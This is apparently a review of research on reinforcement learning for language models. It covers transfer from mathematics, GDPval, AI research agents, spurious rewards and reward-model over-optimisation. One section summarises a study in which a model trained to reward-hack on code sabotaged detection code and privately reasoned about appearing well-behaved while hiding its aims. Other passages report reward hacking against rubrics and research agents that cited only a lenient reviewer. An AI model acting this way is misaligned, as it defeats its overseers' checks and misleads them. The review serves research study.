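One study trained Llama and Qwen models on about 7,500 real user requests, using a reward model to score the responses. In each pair of runs, one model had to reason before responding and the other responded directly. Reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 31.8 to 39.2. But on a general-knowledge exam, one Qwen model that reasoned scored 67.3%, compared with 72.8% for the paired model that responded directly.

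Reasoning that models had learned from mathematics helped them much less. Models that other developers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower, on average, across four chat and writing benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the strongest of these the same reward-model training, and it improved but stayed behind. This comparison is uncontrolled, because the developers used different data and some trained their models to imitate a stronger model's reasoning instead of using reinforcement learning. The comparison between models that reasoned and models that didn't is much better controlled, because nothing else differed.

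Bhaskar and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Yin and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. Yin and colleagues measured how much mathematics training improves a model that can barely answer, while Bhaskar and colleagues compared mathematics-trained models with models trained for chat. Mathematics training improves a weak model, but not to the level that direct training on chat achieves.

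### Professional work: GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of work that people get paid for. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total earnings, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files, and the finished product a professional delivered, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

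For a public subset of 220 tasks, another expert in the same occupation compares the professional's unlabelled work with a model's and decides which is better or whether they tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The blinding is imperfect because models have recognisable habits, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the 2025 paper, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose products won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are OpenAI's figures on its own benchmark, but the improvement is large, and no program can mark most of these tasks.

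OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues score a comparison as 1 if the model's product wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. If $H$ is a person's score and $A$ is the grader's, their agreement is

$$1 - |H - A|$$

averaged over all comparisons. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The five-point difference looks small, but a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. The useful range is therefore narrow, and the grader covers perhaps three-quarters of it. Its agreement with experts was lower for OpenAI's own strong models, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own writing. A developer who trained a model on this grader's verdicts would face the over-optimisation problems of any reward model.

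If two professionals disagree on nearly three comparisons in ten, part of any score depends on who did the grading.

In more recent results, a large gain on technical tasks came with mixed results on office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's adaptation of GDPval. Elo is the chess rating system, and on its usual scale a model rated 45 points lower wins about 44% of direct comparisons. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks with thousands of source files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, equivalent to winning roughly 63% of comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Astra scored 59%, up from Sol's 40%. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, so its lower score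 on that test may come from less effort rather than less ability.

### Research without a metric

AI research is a useful test because some of it can be scored automatically and some can't. Agents already do well on the part that can be scored. For example, the company Prime Intellect reports that agents beat its human baseline at making a small language model train faster, a task where a program measures both time and quality.

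*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on work without a score. The study used the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

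The agents handled the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Beforehand, eleven collaborators had predicted whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, and nine said they would.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other concluded from a few failed attempts that no signal inside the model could help with its problem, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

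Both agents could ask for criticism as they worked. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the paper itself, reviewed draft after draft and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When one outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

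Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that judges research reliably could serve as a training reward. Their experiment doesn't show whether today's models can judge research reliably, because both papers in it deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

There are only two papers here, and the reviewers, who had a favourite answer of their own, knew that an AI had written what they were reading. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how harsh the standard was. The main failures do not seem specific to one system, though, because Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all of them again when they repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software.

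### How wide is the gap in software?

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the size of the gap within software engineering. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas, he puts the horizon at about 20 times what METR measures on its own tasks, where he had expected a factor of four. As of March 2026, he thought agents could do such tasks even when a person would need between a month and several years, though any single attempt would be far less reliable than that suggests.

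He bases this partly on his own trials in two large software projects, where agents produced what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, with poor code quality. He does not name the projects, so others cannot check the estimate. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that such projects split easily into small pieces, so the true horizon may be a few days or a week. On this reading, the agents may succeed as much because the work divides well as because developers could train on it.

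Greenblatt explains that an agent that can easily check its work can write a test suite, run it, see what failed and try again, so one bad decision does little harm. Easy checking therefore helps both when the developer trains the model and when the model does the work. He thinks performance drops most when the model can no longer check its own work, even if the developer could check it in training, and that the further step to work nobody can easily check makes less difference.

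If he is right, the gap between easy- and hard-to-check tasks is a poor measure of failed transfer, because two models with the same underlying skill would perform very differently if only one had a test suite to work against. He does think, though, that models' judgment in situations that aren't clear-cut is improving much more slowly than their general ability, and that it currently doesn't carry over well between fields. This is an impression from his own projects, not a measurement.

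*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a task may look unverifiable today partly because of the limits of current models. A model that judged research well could check its own drafts, which would make research easier to check even though the work itself had not changed. If so, calling a task hard to check is partly a way of saying that models are bad at it, and it explains less than it seems to about why they are bad at it.

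### Why commercial systems can't isolate transfer

GDPval scores rose by 37 points from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, to GPT-5.5. Some of that could be transfer from mathematics and code, but at least three other causes are just as plausible:

- **Direct practice.** Developers can train on office tasks using rubrics, model judges or expert grades, and startups sell imitation workplaces for that purpose. OpenAI has published the requests and files for its 220 tasks, so anyone can write more like them.
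- **Better pretraining.** A larger model that has read more text may write better reports before any reinforcement learning.
- **Better tools and instructions.** Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points simply by telling it to check its formatting and look at its files before submitting.

The large American developers do not publish which tasks they use for reinforcement learning, how many of each, or how they reward them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a rising score on open-ended work comes from transfer and how much from direct training on such work. Failures are equally hard to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues' agents may have shown poor research judgment because skill at checkable tasks does not transfer, or because nobody had trained them in that kind of judgment.

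### Was Karpathy right?

Karpathy, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), calls verifiability "the new most predictive feature" of what AI can learn. He expects AI to improve fastest at checkable work, and creative and strategic work to lag because progress there depends on imitation or on training happening to generalise.

He was right that AI would improve faster on checkable work. Agents that can run a test suite finish software projects far beyond what they manage in other work, and in AI research they do better where there is a number to improve. He was also right not to count on generalisation. The transfer ratio of a half or more comes from raw models, whose gains came partly from learning to finish their sentences. In the one test on a model that could already chat, the ratio was below 0.2, measured in percentage points. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues trained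 a model on mathematics, its scores in law hardly moved.

But he left out a third way to improve open-ended work, which is to reward it directly using an imperfect judge. Reward models raised chat scores far more than verifiers did in both sets of experiments, and training against rubrics raised scores on medical questions. These gains are real only to the extent that the judges are right, and Gemini gave the chat-trained model lower scores, which is a reason to discount the gains. However, human experts graded the early GDPval results, and they judged that models were already close to professionals in 2025 on work with no answer key.

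GDPval also suggests that how fully a task is specified may predict success about as well as whether it can be checked. Its requests state exactly what the professional wants and supply the files. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. The experts' standards stayed the same, but GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they decided badly. Much of the work that is hard to check is also not fully specified, and none of these studies varies how checkable a task is separately from how fully it is specified.

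## What exactly carries over from one kind of task to another?

Practice on mathematics could raise scores elsewhere in three ways. It could bring out ability that the model already had but rarely used, teach general habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake, or teach the model to give answers in the form and length that a grader expects. None of these adds a skill the model lacked, and each stops helping at a different point, so it matters to developers which one is responsible. The evidence suggests that most published gains come from existing ability, though a surprising share of the gains in smaller models comes from format.

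### Training on random rewards

A model can improve in training even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to a detail of the training algorithm. Random rewards make any kind of response more likely about as often as they make it less likely, so the effects should cancel out. But the algorithm caps how far one update can change the probability of a response, and they argue that the cap favours whatever the model already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing a program that it never runs, and the share of its answers with such a program rose from 65% to over 90% during training on uninformative rewards. The training may therefore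 have strengthened a habit that already helped. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI, often gained nothing from the same training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it wrote out the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newly released problems, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

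Later work mostly confirms that the effect depends on the model family. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. Qwen2.5-Math improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

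But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive snapshots of OLMo 2 7B on program-generated arithmetic word problems. An early snapshot learned almost nothing even from correct rewards. A snapshot from the end of pretraining on general text started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. OLMo's developers then trained the model on a curated mixture with more task-focused text. A snapshot from early in that stage started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

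The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also trained two neighbouring snapshots on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later snapshot had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the difference must come from what each model already contained. When the earlier snapshot had written the responses, the later snapshot reached 80.0% in one run, but that run accounts for 66.5 of the roughly 72 points that all sixteen runs gained in total. Identifying that run required the correct answers, so random rewards are useful for studying models but not for training them.

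One of these experiments replaced the questions with random word fragments. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. During training, the model had no problems to solve and no information about right answers, so any improvement had to come from ability it already had.

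Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's outputs are, rather than to anything the model learns from the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the same paper found the cap's bias too small to carry a signal and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. All these accounts agree that what a model learned before reinforcement learning can matter more than the reward.

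### Can the original model catch up with more attempts?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared trained models with the models they came from, giving both many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

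$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, while the trained model solves A on 80% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 40% and the original 6%. With a hundred attempts per problem, the original almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, so it averages 93%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

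Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better than the originals when given few attempts but worse when given many. They concluded that RLVR, as currently practised, makes models better at finding solutions the original could already reach, with some loss of variety, but does not give them fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer on 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school word problems that the models rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for nearly every problem. But these problems are much easier than olympiad-style ones. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if a language model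 judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer, and found the trained models ahead at every number of attempts.

In other experiments, the original model did not overtake the trained one. Yin and colleagues gave their models up to 32 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems. The models they had trained on mathematics, web questions and chat all beat the original at every number of attempts, although 32 may be too few for the original to catch up. Wu and colleagues also report that training Qwen with correct rewards on fresh arithmetic problems took it past the original's ceiling. They treat the original's rate of success in at least one of 16 attempts as a plausible estimate of that ceiling.

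The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The model learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. So reinforcement learning can add skill, at least on narrow tasks that the starting model had little training on. The shorter runs in most studies seem to add much less.

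The distinction matters more when a verifier is available while the model does the work. A programmer with a good test suite can generate a hundred attempts and keep one that passes, so a model that never solves problem B is much less useful to them. The baker's lawyer has no program to pick the best of a hundred memos, so she needs the first one to be good. For her, a model that reliably uses ability it already had is almost as useful as one that has learned something new.

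### How little practice is enough

If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, a small amount should improve the model a lot, and the subject of the training should hardly matter. Both predictions hold in the small models that researchers have tested.

In Yin and colleagues' chat training, 1,000 requests raised MATH-500 accuracy by 4.8 points and 5,000 raised it by 7.6, so the first thousand produced nearly two-thirds of the gain. On HumanEval, the first thousand produced the entire gain. A little chat training therefore brings out most of the math ability that more of it would.

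In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight mathematics problems had raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 32.1 points by the time the reward levelled off, and training it on eight science problems had raised it by 32.3. The model can't have learned competition mathematics from eight science questions. Some of the gain may be memory, because Wu and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which shows much less sign of having seen the test, gained 7.3 points from eight science problems, about two-thirds of what it gained from eight mathematics problems.

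### Habits of reasoning

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training and that the model began to write "wait" and recheck its steps. This looks like a general habit, and rechecking steps is useful in law as well as algebra.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much such habits matter. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved a great deal, but Llama hardly improved. Before training, Qwen's attempts already contained more checking and backtracking than Llama's. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits first, it caught up with Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

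That is good evidence that habits matter, but Llama acquired them by imitation, and reinforcement learning then strengthened them. Rahman and colleagues repaired Llama in the same order, training it on worked reasoning first and with rewards afterwards. They also found that Llama carried less over to new problems than Qwen did, even though its answers stayed more varied throughout training. Whether a model's steps supported its answer predicted success better than how varied its answers were.

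To see what training had changed, Huan and colleagues checked how the starting model would have ranked each word that a trained model wrote. On a puzzle about the weights of imaginary creatures, the ranking changed for 15 words after reinforcement learning and for 390 after supervised fine-tuning. The words that reinforcement learning promoted included "now", "define" and "add". Fine-tuning repeatedly promoted "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", even when the task was to write a resignation email. In this example, words of hesitation like these came from copying a stronger model's solutions rather than from rewards for right answers. R1-Zero trained for far longer, which may explain why it behaved differently.

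They also measured how far training moved the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes while it reads a text. They reduced each layer's activations to their two main directions of variation, averaged over the layers, and calculated the distance between the averages before and after training.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
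|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning changed the model least and raised its mathematics scores most, as one would expect if the model already had most of the ability. Fine-tuning on short solutions changed the model most and taught it the least mathematics, so the size of the change does not measure how much a model has learned.

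Huan and colleagues also think the distances explain why fine-tuning harmed unrelated skills, but the last column supports this only weakly. On tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on long reasoning moved the model almost equally far, yet only the fine-tuned model's scores collapsed. Two directions are also a very coarse summary of a model's activations, and a new skill could easily depend on others.

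### Where the answer goes

In some studies, a change in answer format accounts for most of the gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly both before and after training on mathematics. The original model ends with "The correct answer is B", while the trained model writes B inside the marked box it learned to use in that training. A script that reads only the box scores the first answer as wrong.

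Lyu tested four released pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each an original and a version trained on mathematics, on three general multiple-choice tests. Scoring scripts copied from public code showed that the training raised scores by an average of 22.5 points. A single script that read answers equally well inside and outside a box found a gain of 4.0 points in the same outputs. So 82% of the apparent gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. Language models that read a sample of the responses without the answer key put that share at 77%.

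Whether training appears to produce a gain can depend on the script. On one test, for the same outputs from one pair of models, the measured change was a gain of 30.6 points with two scripts, a gain of 1.0 with a third, and a loss of 1.8 with a fourth. Lyu did not reproduce the evaluations in any published paper, so the 82% can't be used to correct other results. But most of the papers Lyu surveyed also extracted multiple-choice answers from generated text.

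Getting used to a format can also raise scores on mathematics benchmarks, even though the models usually box their answers there. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's original models lost much of their accuracy on MATH-500 when the questions came in the chat format used for training. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model getting used to that format. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math just for writing a boxed answer raised its score by 13.8 points, about half the gain from correct rewards. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They found that most of the papers had understated the starting scores.

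Some formatting gains make a model more useful to readers. Yin and colleagues' model, for example, learned to finish its replies. But such gains are not evidence that mathematical reasoning has carried over to another subject.

### Guessing

RLVR usually rewards only right answers. "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess sometimes scores a point, so a model does best by never admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks, most of which grade this way. Its example is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank o4-mini higher, because it got 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22%.

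Those two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the guessing. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song et al., 2025) tested this more directly by giving models mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. After standard reinforcement learning, the rate at which models declined to answer fell by more than 80%. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable, and rewarding models for recognising them, restored most of the caution with little loss of accuracy. The caution also carried over to factual questions, which the models had not practised. It seems to transfer between subjects about as readily as other habits do.

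Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be and penalising mistakes accordingly. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, and a model that is only half sure expects to lose a point by answering. A script can compute this reward as easily as the usual one. The habit of guessing is therefore a consequence of how developers have chosen to score answers, and mechanical verification does not require it.

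### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking is harder to contain. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined what happened when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers first gave a pretrained model general knowledge of reward hacks, through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in Anthropic's real coding environments, choosing ones with known weaknesses.

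The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to coding rewards, in ways nobody had trained it to behave. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about appearing well-behaved while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with fictional criminals.

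The usual safety training, on ordinary conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. It worked better to prevent the model from learning to exploit the check, to make the safety training more varied, or to tell the model during training that exploiting the check was acceptable in this setting. With the last method, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, the model exploited the check in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

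The success of that last measure suggests that a broader tendency to behave badly was carrying over. The coding tricks themselves were useless in a conversation about goals. But in the text that models learn from, people who cheat often do other bad things, so training a model to cheat against its instructions may strengthen all of these behaviours together. When the model has permission to exploit the check, doing so no longer counts as cheating. Betley and colleagues had seen something similar earlier in 2025, when fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it hostile in unrelated conversations.

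Anthropic chose weak environments and supplied knowledge of the exploits, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training. Models also differ in how susceptible they are. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to hack even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. It adds that a model too weak to ever produce an exploit cannot be rewarded for one.

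### What should grow with scale

Each explanation of the useful gains makes a different prediction about larger models and longer training.

| If training mainly | A larger starting model should | Longer training should |
|---|---|---|
| brings out existing ability | gain more, unless earlier training has already brought it out | give quick gains, then level off |
| teaches habits | gain less, because it has more of the habits already | help until the habits are reliable |
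| teaches format | gain little | add nothing after the early steps |
| builds new skill | learn harder tasks | keep helping, mostly on the tasks it practises |

Gains from learning the answer format look the least likely to last. Lyu could measure only one larger pair of original and trained models, with 32 billion parameters. Format accounted for about 2% of that pair's apparent gain, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. The training recipe also differed, so the model's size may not explain why the share was so small. Commercial developers start with models that can already chat, so they should gain almost nothing from format.

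Existing ability grows with pretraining, and a model's score may not show how much it has. Two of Mao and colleagues' snapshots scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A model that is larger or pretrained on more text should therefore have more ability to bring out. But a developer can bring it out only once, and Yin and colleagues' mathematics gains came mostly from the first thousand requests. The weak transfer to conversation in Llama also fits this, since Llama had already been through instruction training.

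The only useful effect that more reinforcement learning should keep producing is new skill, which seems to carry over mainly to tasks similar to those in training. Hu and colleagues' second pass through their mathematics problems added almost nothing. Nvidia's model kept improving over a long training run, but it trained on five kinds of task. Longer training probably needs new tasks to be worth the computing, and a developer should not count on it to improve performance in subjects missing from the training mixture.

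The unwanted habits behave differently. Larger models still have an incentive to guess, because guessing scores at least as well as admitting ignorance, though a model that knows more will guess less often. The fix takes few resources and does not depend on model size. Reward hacking should get worse with both model size and training time if nobody closes the gaps in the checks, because both give a model more chances to find them. In Anthropic's experiment, reward hacking also spread much further from the training tasks than mathematical skill has in any of the studies of transfer. This comparison is rough because the results come from different models under different conditions. Still, it gives a developer who plans to scale up training on mechanical checks a reason to spend as much effort on finding gaps in the checks as on writing more of them.

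## How far can reinforcement learning scale on mechanical checks alone?

A developer who rewards a model only through mechanical checks can keep training as long as there are new checkable tasks, but the model improves at other work only through transfer. Adding reward models lets the developer train on any kind of work, but only until the reward stops tracking quality. Which approach goes further depends on how soon the reward stops tracking quality, how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does, and how much checkable tasks cost.

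### The law of over-optimisation

DeepSeek limited its use of reward models for fear of reward hacking. Three years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before quality falls. Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

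They measured the distance that training had moved a model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

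$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of 2.72 with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls back to zero at 7.39. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak moves out to 4.48 and the gain rises to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ changed smoothly with it, so they could predict the peak for a reward model of a given size.

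For best-of-*n* sampling, where the reward model only picks the best of $n$ responses, the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too.

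The law has an important gap for anyone planning to scale up, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of the model being trained, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance. In October 2026, the overview in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still relied on those two sizes for its claim that over-optimisation depends only weakly on the size of the trained model.

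### Do better judges postpone the decline?

Collecting more preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their explanation is that optimising against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random candidates. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve stands only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, and a limited number of comparisons can identify the best of only a limited number of candidates. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation risks chasing the reward model's errors.

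Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The formula accounted for about 95% or more of the variation in peak quality. Over that range, $M$ grew 500-fold while $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by 40%. Doubling the gain through data alone would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a model against the reward, so reinforcement learning may behave differently.

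Enlarging the judge looks more worthwhile. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models against model judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They scored the results with a gold model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes, which agreed with the votes 79% of the time. When the writer had 4 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter judge produced the best results, so enlarging the judge still helped when it was already well above the writer's size.

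A more accurate judge did not always train a better writer, however. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict, but they trained lower-rated writers in seven of eight comparisons. An early version of one judge, which scored 79.2% on the fixed test, trained a better writer than a later version that scored 82.3%. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a developer who picks a judge by its test score may not get the best writer.

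The gold ratings may also overstate how good the writers are. In one setting where the verdict-only judge won, 94% of the writer's stories at its peak began with the same line. A judge that sees one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition. When Raychev and colleagues asked a much larger judge to compare the writers, it chose those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give.

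Training on rubrics shows the same rise and fall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then rechecked the verdicts. The researchers counted how often all three denied credit for a criterion that the training judge had just begun to credit.

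| Training judge | Medicine: newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Science: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench's clinical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. This is the clearest evidence so far that a better judge delays the decline, although the run was too short to show whether a decline comes later.

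The strong judge could not fix flaws in the rubrics. Judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, but those that didn't see it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the criteria mostly rewarded including things. A proof checker has the same limitation when the theorem is badly stated, but a rubric can go wrong in many more places, and someone has to write a new one for every question.

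A poor reward can make a model worse very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a reward that only approximated correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model had learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

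Evidence on the effect of the trained model's size is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues saw nearly the same growth in wrongly credited criteria for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues trained two writers against a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned. The 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter writer around step 320. If the second result holds generally, each larger generation of models will need a larger judge to train for as long as the last one did.

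### How much faster does a whole job get?

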